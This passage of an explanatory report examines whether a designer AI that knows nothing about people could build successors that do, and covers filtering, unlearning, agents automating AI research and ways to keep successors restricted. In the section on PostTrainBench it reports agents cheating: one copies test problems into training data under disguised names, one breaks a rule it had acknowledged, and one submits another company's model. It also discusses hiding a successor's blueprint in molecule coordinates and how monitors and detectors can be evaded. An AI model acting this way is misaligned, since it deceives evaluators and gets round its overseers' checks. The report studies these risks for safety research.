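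A strong model trained by a weaker one can outperform its teacher. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 learned from the labels of a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and the performance it reached when trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded confident predictions. Burns and colleagues argue that the weak teacher doesn't have to teach the strong model anything new, because the strong model already represents the task well from its earlier training and the labels only need to get it to use what it has learned.

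Later theory supports this account. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that training on a weak teacher's labels draws out features the strong student had already learned. The student also keeps its knowledge of other tasks, including knowledge the teacher never had. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the quality of the weak teacher still limits the result, and warns that a student trained for too long starts to copy the teacher's mistakes.

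A model trained on a teacher's marks would be very unlikely to inherit the restrictions on the teacher's knowledge. Suppose a system trained only on science marks a million proofs as right or wrong, and engineers use the marks to improve a model that has read the web. The improved model would be better at proofs and would still know as much about people as before.

The experiments only partially match that case. The weak teachers were worse than their students at everything, whereas a restricted system would be strong in some subjects and lack knowledge of others. The teachers were also trained on human text, like their students. Results were poorest on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people would prefer. This task was the closest to modelling people, so a designer with no knowledge of people might be a poor source of labels for it. But someone else could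 still use better labels to draw out the student's knowledge of people.

### A copy trained further on open data

Builders might also continue training the restricted system on whatever data they have. The successor would have the same gap in its knowledge until the new data filled it. Several groups have measured how long that takes, using models whose developers had removed a subject from the training data.

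O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the total. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they judged each possible answer separately, and their general abilities did not suffer.

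The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training did. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid both suppression methods the researchers tested.

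Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle would be finding good data, because specialist text on dangerous biology is scarce and expensive to collect. That obstacle would not protect a restriction on knowledge of people, because text about people is plentiful and mostly free.

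Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) directly compared unlearning with filtering in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and measured how many tokens of biology text a restricted version needed to match an unrestricted one. A version restricted by a standard unlearning method needed 13 million tokens, while one trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science raised this to 92 million, only 8 per cent more.

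The effect of filtering training data depends on model size, which matters more for very capable systems. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical content from the training data. They filtered individual tokens because medical phrases can appear in articles about other subjects. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

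Larger models also needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell faster with model size for unlearning than for filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with the best filtering needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, so filtering is the more durable of the two.

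### Leaks and facts in the prompt

A gap left by filtering training data can start to close before anyone retrains the model, because filters miss some of what they are meant to remove. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The model's ability to predict Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 trained on English documents that occasionally included a French phrase, and that its developers could still get basic French out of it.

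A gap in a model's knowledge can also close without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly when they had only the question, but both they and the unfiltered models did well when they also had the abstract. Suppression after training gave some protection because it made the model worse at using the abstract, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied abstracts.

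For a restricted system, a page about an operator in the prompt might therefore partly make up for the missing training data. But the filtered models were well placed to use the text in their prompts, because they had ordinary English and a good deal of general biology and lacked only one specialist topic. A system trained without any description of a person would have much less to connect the page to. None of these studies removed a subject that large, so how much less is unknown.

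### Knowing which subjects are missing

A model that understands nothing about a subject might still be able to recognize it. Rathi and Radford used a simple classifier to tell medical words from non-medical ones based on the internal activity of their filtered models. It did almost as well as it did with unfiltered models, and the difference shrank as the models grew. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model with the best filtering refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions.

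The likely reason is that the model separates familiar text from unfamiliar text, which requires no medical knowledge. The same classifier had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models, because both were unfamiliar.

A designer with no concept of a person might still get a hint that its successor has one, because it might notice that some of the successor's training data or outputs were unlike anything it had seen. But it would react the same way to a poem, a legal contract or a new branch of chemistry. People would also have to train it to treat unfamiliar material as a reason to stop, as Rathi and Radford did with their examples of refusals.

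### Traits and gaps

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, such as laboratory facts. They suggest it works less well for propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can show these without any precise knowledge. They contrast their results with attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models easier to provoke into harmful replies.

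A model of people is hard to filter out of training data. Much of it is knowledge spread through nearly everything people write. A filter that removed documents about people would discard most of the web, so a developer would have to choose the few kinds of text to keep, as STEM AI proposes.

The experiments suggest that models pass on traits and gaps in knowledge differently. A trait affects a teacher's outputs, so a student that copies those outputs can acquire it, even from numbers or scores. A gap lasts only until the student learns the subject from another source. Students of teachers that had unlearned a subject kept the gap because they learned only from the teachers' predictions. The filtered models kept theirs until they received enough text on the missing subject or read the answer in a prompt.

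This could make some restrictions more heritable than others. If a designer has a trained reluctance to discuss people, a successor that started as its copy and learned from its outputs might come to share that reluctance. A designer that has never heard of people has no such reluctance to pass on. Ignorance may be the safer restriction for the designer, because nobody can persuade it to use knowledge it doesn't have, but it may also be the restriction its successors lose first. This is conjecture, since the preferences in these experiments were mostly for animals and colours, and nobody has tested a reluctance of this kind.

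None of the studies let a restricted system freely design a successor. People chose every architecture and loss function, what the teacher would produce, and what else the student would learn from. The missing subjects were also narrow: a language, two arithmetic operations, medicine, and parts of biology. Most of the models were far smaller than those companies now deploy.

| Case | What passed to the student | What did not | Model sizes (parameters) |
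|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on a teacher's number lists (Nief and colleagues; Tang and colleagues) | Preferences, strongly when both started from the same model | Most or all of the preference when they started from different models | 160 million to 7 billion; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, sizes undisclosed |
| Fresh student of an unlearned teacher (Lee and colleagues) | The teacher's remaining skills and its gap | The teacher's ability to relearn the subject quickly | 100 million and 300 million; 2 billion for a student that started from the teacher's weights, shrunk by a quarter |
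| Strong student trained on a weak teacher's labels (Burns and colleagues) | Guidance on the task and some of the teacher's errors | The teacher's general weakness | GPT-4 family, sizes undisclosed |
| Filtered model trained further on the missing subject (O'Brien and colleagues; Shilov and colleagues; Rathi and Radford) | General abilities, and the gap for a limited time | The gap, once the model had enough text on the subject | 61 million to 6.9 billion |
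| Filtered model given the missing facts in its prompt (O'Brien and colleagues) | General reading ability | The gap, for questions that the passage answered | 6.9 billion |

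## AI systems already used to build AI

In the distillation experiments, people made all the design decisions. AI companies now leave some of these decisions to language models, which write training code, run experiments and prepare data for new models. None of these language models is restricted, because they all learned from human text. Their use can show which parts of AI development a machine can do and how much companies want to automate them, but a system without a model of people might do the same work much worse.

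### Faster training code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search like the one behind Primer, except that a language model makes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user normally supplies the evaluator, the program that scores each new version. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists applications to data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler output and matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in neural-network training.

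Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix-multiplication routine for its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, and that this had cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The faster routine calculates the same products, so it doesn't change what the model learns.

The evaluator for such a routine only checks the answers and measures the time, so it needs no knowledge of people. Other evaluators take much more work to build. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. A restricted designer would need people to do this work, or would have to learn to do it.

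Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how slow the original code was and do not represent savings in real training runs.

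### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

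Anthropic's most ambitious example is a research project on the weak-to-strong problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. Two people recovered roughly 23 per cent of the performance gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent, using a combined 800 hours of running time and about $18,000 of computing. (An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as a command line.) The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

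Choosing a direction is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than what the researcher did 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

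In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research organization Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI works without people. At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic put 26 per cent of its work at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, which includes work that an AI does under close human direction. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier AL4 figure as 1 per cent in March.

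Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. It reported that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screens each action before an agent carries it out, and a second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and sends about 50 cases a week to people. Arbital envisaged a person checking each new area of human modelling by hand, which would be impossible at this scale.

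OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

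The agents still depend on people, according to OpenAI's own data. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

### An independent test of open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions without a fixed score. These were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the expected data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and full access to the web.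 The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

Both papers were rejected. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper 1. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and run hundreds of experiments, and they needed help with the engineering only once, when the researchers had to fix a software bug. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

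The agents mainly lacked judgement. They tested their most promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then abandoned them. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When their drafts failed automated review, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

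Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the result fits Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, where the agents had a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development at the leading companies requires open-ended research and how much consists of improving known scores. A restricted designer would be much more useful for improving known scores.

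Better knowledge of people probably wouldn't have fixed the main failures. Claude had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and still abandoned good ideas too early. The agent also did worse on the question about tables than on the one about personas, even though the tables question needed less knowledge of people. Reviewers complained about unclear writing too, but that would matter less for a restricted designer, which could produce a better training method without being able to explain it well.

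### Agents that train other models

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers also do much of their safety training at this stage. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training on their own. Each agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target benchmark, one graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It had to find its own data and write its own training code. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model.

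In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 at writing short computer programs. Claude's first attempt at training used 203,178 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, found that a missing configuration file was stopping the evaluation, and trained again with 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent. Using Claude for the run cost $4.62.

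Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent overall. The table compares its average scores across the four base models with those of the base models and of the versions their developers post-trained.

| Task | How the test assigns scores | Base models | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | Exact match | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School arithmetic | Exact match | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
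| Competition mathematics | Exact match | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Graduate-level science | Exact match | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Writing programs | Running the program | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice | Another language model | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | Another language model | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Much of the improvement came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The base models averaged 18.1 without any training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Agents sometimes beat the developers on a single task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma's score for function calls to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's version. However, Google had trained its model to do many other things.

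The agents did not consistently do worse on tasks that involve people more, which suggests that knowledge of people was not their main obstacle. Opus 4.6 closed 28 per cent of the gap to the developers' versions in health advice, more than in writing programs. It closed only 9 per cent in creative writing, but also only 12 per cent in competition mathematics. The pattern might be different for agents that knew nothing about people.

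Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's average score from 4.5 to 36.5, and Alibaba's own version scored 44.8. These averages aren't comparable with those in the table, which cover four models. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the average to 30.8, slightly less than the 31.7 that Rank and colleagues got from the same base model with worked examples in the prompt. But Opus 4.8's version beat Alibaba's at health advice, 32.6 to 29.6.

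Nearly all the agents trained the model on examples of good answers. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, with rewards based on simple checks for correct answers. Rank and colleagues note that agents can easily set up training on examples because the method is so common on the internet. A restricted system could learn this method from technical documents if its developers allowed it to read about machine learning.

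Developers can also train agents specifically to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a method that generates runnable post-training tasks and trains a model on them. If the tasks had numerical scores, the same approach might work for a restricted designer.

### Cheating and missing safeguards

Rank and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating in the agents' code. It flagged 23 cases across five agents, including 12 in 84 runs of Opus 4.6. In one case, Opus 4.6 had copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, but the evidence is mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average score and no flags.

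Some agents broke rules they had earlier acknowledged. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. After several failed attempts at training, it used them to generate data anyway, about seven hours into the run. The rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see. In another run, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 abandoned training and submitted Alibaba's finished assistant.

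A restricted designer with internet access could use the same shortcuts. Alibaba's assistant and OpenAI's models both contain models of people. A designer trying only to raise a score could copy one of these systems, or train a successor on its outputs, without having any concept of a person.

Rank and colleagues report no test of whether the trained models kept the safeguards of the agents that trained them. They instructed the agents only to get the highest possible score without breaking the rules against cheating, so an agent that refuses dangerous requests would have had no particular reason to train another model to refuse them. Rank and colleagues propose future experiments on whether agents would insert backdoors or evade oversight during post-training. Researchers could run a simpler test of whether safeguards carry over by giving the trained model some requests that the agent refuses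 and comparing its answers with those of the base model.

Companies have already used one model to help train another. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, saving its researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI did not mention this contribution in the 81-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks.

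### Which steps need knowledge of people

OpenAI classifies its agents' work into six phases taken from Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. These phases don't separate work that needs knowledge of people from work that doesn't. For example, building a dataset could mean generating arithmetic problems or writing realistic conversations between patients and doctors.

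The table below divides the work by the knowledge it requires. The last column is an inference, because none of the agents described here was restricted.

| Step | What guides the work | Could a restricted designer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Running time and correctness checks | Very likely |
| Choosing architectures and optimizers | Loss or accuracy | Likely, since much simpler programs have done parts of it |
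| Running and repairing training jobs | Error messages and technical documentation | Likely, if it can read the documentation |
| Training on mathematics and programming problems | Answers that a program can check | Likely |
| Collecting text for general training | File sizes, sources and later test scores | Partly: it could download text but would judge its content badly |
| Writing conversations and examples of preferred answers | What people ask for and like | Unlikely without existing data |
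| Judging advice or creative writing | How people would react | Unlikely without an outside judge |
| Choosing research goals | What would be useful, and to whom | Only if the goal doesn't depend on people's needs |

Five of PostTrainBench's seven tasks, which have 73 per cent of the weight in its average, are scored by checking for exact answers or running the model's code. That share reflects the choice of benchmarks, not how much of AI development a restricted designer could do. Even the first four steps might be harder than they look, because today's agents learned to repair software partly from people describing their problems to one another, and developers might have to remove those discussions from a restricted system's training data.

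A restricted designer could still often get around the steps that need knowledge of people. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5-mini scored the creative writing and health advice. A designer could try many training recipes and keep the one with the highest score, as Primer's search did with scores from English text. It could also download conversations written by people or other models. Opus 4.5 did not need to download any for one health task, because it could write a patient's complaint about headaches and a suitable reply itself.

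A successor trained on web text would also learn to model people before any post-training. Post-training on conversations and preferred answers makes the successor more useful, and developers use much the same methods to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A restricted designer working alone would therefore be worst at the part of training that adds many of the safeguards. It might be able to build a successor that understands people well but not know how to train that successor to treat them safely.

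## Ways to keep a successor restricted

An AI designer that knows nothing about people can't be trusted to keep its successor ignorant of them, so its developers need another way to ensure this. They could change what the designer knows, what it is allowed to hand over, how it reasons, what it wants, or how the successor is trained.

An example helps to compare these remedies. A company has a restricted system for materials science that was trained only on physics, chemistry, mathematics and programming. Its engineers want to test thousands of alloys in simulation. For each alloy, they use quantum mechanics to calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms slightly and repeat. This is slow, so they ask the system for a faster simulator.

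The system returns a program in two parts. One part reads a file of earlier simulations. The other is a network with a billion adjustable numbers and a procedure that adjusts them until the network predicts the next entry in the file. After training, the program estimates forces thousands of times faster than the quantum calculation. Materials scientists already use neural networks for this purpose, but in this program only the file reader is specific to atoms. Given a file of emails instead, the network will learn to predict emails and, through them, the people who write them. The engineers asked only for a simulator, but the code they received also contains the architecture and training procedure for a general learner.

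### Forbidding machine learning as a subject

Developers could try to keep the designer from learning how to build AIs that learn. They could filter material about machine learning out of its training data or give it a list of permitted topics. The list suits a known-algorithm AI, which, according to Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, might get its power from something like a very large computing cluster instead of from rewriting itself.

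Arbital suggests that if human monitors had to approve every new subject, leaving a dangerous subject off the list might be most of what is needed to keep a system away from it. It would leave off distant superintelligences and strategies for manipulating programmers. Machine learning could naturally be left off too, though the entry doesn't mention it. That would mainly stop the system from designing architectures and training recipes. It would do less to stop it from producing datasets, because a system can write out bracket strings or simulation logs without knowing that anyone will train a model on them.

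Arbital warns that the list works only if the AI never evades it, even unintentionally, and that this requires a great deal of human vigilance. In its example, an AI opens one new area of human modelling per second, or 86,400 a day. Spending one minute checking each area would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

Even constant supervision might miss some of the ways an AI could evade its restrictions. Arbital compares the AI to humans, who couldn't rewrite their brains to do arithmetic differently, so they built calculators out of the materials around them. An AI that would prefer to think in a way its design doesn't allow might likewise build something that can think that way.

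The materials-science system could get around the ban without any such wish, because the boundary between machine learning and the rest of mathematics is blurred. Suppose its list permits curve fitting. To fit a curve f with adjustable numbers w to measurements (xᵢ, yᵢ), one minimizes

L(w) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))²

This is a loss function, and when w is large it is usually minimized by gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy described in 1847. The method that fits three adjustable numbers in a school exercise can also train a neural network with a billion. The system could therefore write the simulator without leaving its permitted topics. The search in *AutoML-Zero* reached much the same method starting from empty programs. Developers could also forbid curve fitting, but then the system couldn't calibrate an instrument.

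Filtering is more likely to work against advanced designs. Attention layers don't appear in a calculus textbook, and a system that had to reinvent them might produce a much weaker learner. Filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues give this some support, since their models lost one specialist subject, dangerous biology, and kept their general abilities. But dangerous biology is easier to separate from the rest of science than machine learning is from statistics.

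The ban also puts developers at a competitive disadvantage. According to Arbital, they would give up whatever capability an AI could gain by improving itself, and nobody knows whether an AI restricted this way could reach an important level of capability first. One commenter on the entry thought the approach was doomed unless the world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire, because developers would have to coordinate to resist using more efficient systems.

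The same commenter saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. The commenter added that if an AI designs new systems against its developers' wishes, they have already lost control of it, so the new systems make little difference. That argument doesn't cover the materials-science system, which did exactly what the engineers asked. A reply in the thread that is closer to this case predicts that AI systems that create other AI algorithms will not help with controlling them. It cites Eurisko, a program that improved itself to some extent, but whose creator, Douglas Lenat, still had to deal with every problem of control.

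### Restricting outputs to forms people can check

Developers could instead let the system know about machine learning but accept only certain kinds of output, such as a proof that software can check line by line, or a molecule given as a list of atoms and their positions. A narrow enough format would exclude architectures, training recipes and datasets. However, an output can fit the format and still contain a learning algorithm.

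A proof can contain a successor. A restricted system could prove the theorem "some procedure finds a rule with less than 1 per cent error from these examples" by spelling out the procedure, and logicians know how to turn many such proofs into working programs. Proof-checking software confirms that the theorem follows from the axioms, but it does not check what else the procedure could do. People could avoid receiving a successor this way by choosing the theorem themselves and destroying the proof once the software has checked it. They would then learn only one bit, that the theorem is provable. That can be valuable if the theorem is that a bridge design will hold its load, but most engineering requests need a longer answer.

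A molecule is a safer output, but its coordinates could still hide a blueprint for a successor. Fifty atoms have 150 coordinates, which hold 1,500 bits at 10 bits each, and Arora and Zhang's blueprints for image classifiers took between 362 and 1,032 bits. However, a hidden blueprint does nothing until someone decodes it, and a chemist who makes the molecule has no reason to. Developers could also use their own software to shift the atoms to the nearest minimum-energy arrangement, which would erase most hidden messages. If the system then had 1,000 equally good molecules to choose from, its choice could carry only about 10 bits. Larger structures, such as the nanotechnology that Hubinger lists among the uses of STEM AI, are riskier because a device with millions of atoms could itself be a computer that learns.

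The engineers, however, asked for software, which is the hardest output to check. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs improve their predictions as they see more data and others don't, so no procedure can always tell which do. Inspectors can still recognize many programs that learn this way, and they can reject every program they are unsure about, but they will then reject many harmless ones.

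Hubinger raises another reason that recognition is hard even in principle. He discusses microscope AI, a proposal to train a model only to predict and then have people study what it has learned. The proposal requires telling optimization from modelling, and he calls it an open question whether there is a sensible way to do this. A world model that can answer questions about an agent's best action probably has to run some kind of optimization. The company's inspectors would face a similar ambiguity, because the simulator models alloys by learning from examples.

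A stricter format would settle the matter. The company could accept only the coefficients of a fixed formula, such as the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard approximation for the energy of two atoms at distance r:

V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

The system would supply ε and σ for each pair of elements. An alloy of five elements has 15 kinds of pair, counting pairs of the same element, so the whole output is 30 numbers. The formula has no rule for changing those numbers, so it can't learn from a file of emails. It also describes metals poorly, because the force between two metal atoms depends on the other atoms nearby. The engineers would get a fast simulator with bad predictions. They might do better to ask the system for an alloy, which they could make and test, than for a tool to find one.

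### Controlling optimization inside the model

Hubinger worried mainly about learners that arise inside STEM AI. He found it somewhat unclear what developers should do about them, but he saw two options.

One way to keep a successor restricted is to prevent learned optimization altogether, so that the trained model never runs a search of its own. Developers would inspect the model with transparency tools and halt if they found any sign of search, so they would not need to judge whether the search's objective was safe. The method fails if nobody can tell optimization from modelling, or if the tools detect the search only after the model has become deceptive and started hiding it.

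The other option is to allow search but make sure it is myopic. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the right answer, while a non-myopic model chooses it for its consequences. Suppose that starting a training job would lose the system 5 points on its present task but gain it 50 points next month. A non-myopic system would start the job for the net gain of 45, but a myopic one would not, because only the loss of 5 affects its choice. A model that ignores the consequences of its answers has no reason to deceive anyone, and Hubinger hopes that developers could verify myopia more easily than they could detect deception directly.

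For another proposal on his list, Hubinger distinguishes a model that treats each step separately from one that treats each whole episode separately. Treating whole episodes separately could be much harder to verify, because it may be a far less natural way for a model to behave, but a design project with many trial simulations would probably need it. Hubinger hopes that both options will be easier for a model that doesn't model humans.

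Avoiding internal search and making the designer myopic both affect how the designer works, but neither restricts the successor it designs. A model with no internal search might still predict what a good architecture looks like, just as it predicts how a protein folds. Myopia doesn't help with the simulator either. The engineers judge the program on speed and accuracy, and the general learner scores well immediately, so a myopic system could still produce it. Myopia would remove one incentive for the system to launch a successor on its own, but it would not affect a successor that people build from the system's answers.

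A ban on search would also limit what a system could do. Finding the strongest alloy below a given weight, for example, is an optimization problem, and a system that could not search would have to leave it to programs written by people. Hubinger argues for both options but reports no experiments on them.

### Putting the restriction into the designer's goals

An AI system that wanted both itself and its successors to stay ignorant of people would have no reason to build the equivalent of Arbital's calculator, so its developers might not need to check every output. *Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, similarly requires successors to obey shutdown commands.

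A goal of not modelling people could also help if the designer later learned about them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes models that behave well only because they lack the time or information to find a worse but more effective strategy. A system that is safe because it doesn't understand people may be one of these, and learning a few facts about its operators could change its behaviour. The goal would still apply after it learned those facts.

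To hold such a goal, however, the designer has to distinguish models of people from other models. It would need the same kind of detector as Arbital's behaviorist genie, which requires a lot of knowledge about humans. For example, hourly electricity use can show when people go to bed, but only a system that knows about bedtime can recognize this. A designer that knew enough about humans to follow its goal would no longer be restricted.

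Developers could keep the detector separate and give the designer only a yes or no for each design. Each answer carries at most one bit, so the designer would learn little about people. But the designer would be searching for designs that pass. If the detector wrongly passes one forbidden design in 10,000, a designer that submits 100,000 of them will get about ten through without intending to deceive anyone.

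A more practical approach is to choose goals that don't mention people. The designer could require its successor to train only on a fixed list of files, each identified by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. To apply that rule, the designer has to understand files but not people. It could also prefer the least general design that does the job. In an alloy, identical atoms are interchangeable, and if the whole block rotates, the forces rotate with it. A network with these facts built into its structure often predicts forces better than a general one, and it would be bad at reading emails, where word order matters. The company might get a simulator that was safer and more accurate.

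A preference of this kind affects all three products, but only through the designer's own choices. An engineer could still delete the hash check in a minute, or swap the specialized network for a general one. Giving the system the preference may also be hard. *Relaxed adversarial training* points out that adding a requirement to the loss ensures only that a model meets it on average in conditions like those of training. A model that runs its own search may also pursue something other than what the loss rewards.

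### Restricting each successor again

Whoever trains the successor can restrict it directly, by filtering its data and getting someone else's approval before training starts. This doesn't depend on the designer's cooperation, and it covers all three products if the filter also screens any dataset the designer wrote. In terms of the information bound, filtering limits E, the successor's other sources of knowledge, as well as D. The filtering experiments show that a gap made by filtering lasts longer than one made by unlearning. However, the filtered successor can't do any job that requires understanding people. Approval rules are newer than filtering and have changed quickly.

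In March 2024, participants at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a conference series for scientists and governance experts, agreed on a list of red lines. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* forbids AI systems to replicate or upgrade themselves without explicit human approval and help. It also covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The participants asked governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability, and asked developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later IDAIS meeting, specified that developers should demonstrate this to domestic authorities.

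These statements are non-binding recommendations. *Global call for AI red lines* describes a 2025 letter that urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The letter did not specify what the red lines should be, but it mentioned autonomous replication of AI systems as a possible one.

The Beijing rule would probably not prohibit the simulator. An untrained network has no abilities, and after training on alloys it has fewer than the system that designed it. The engineers also approved the training and carried it out. If someone later trained the network on emails, it might have greater abilities than its designer, but the designer would have no part in that decision.

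A rule that requires registration above a certain amount of training computation would also miss a small successor. Training a network with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 80,000 times as many. Such thresholds also become less effective if the restricted system designs more efficient architectures. If an architecture needs a tenth of the computation for the same result, a successor that would have been just over the threshold falls well below it.

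AI companies also set their own thresholds. The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, compares the policies of three developers. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment, and tests typically take place during training and both before and after deployment. Some companies' policies include a threshold for the ability to automate AI research. A materials-science system could fall well short of that threshold and still produce one very good learner. Policies can also leave some models out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases.

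### OpenAI's safety cases

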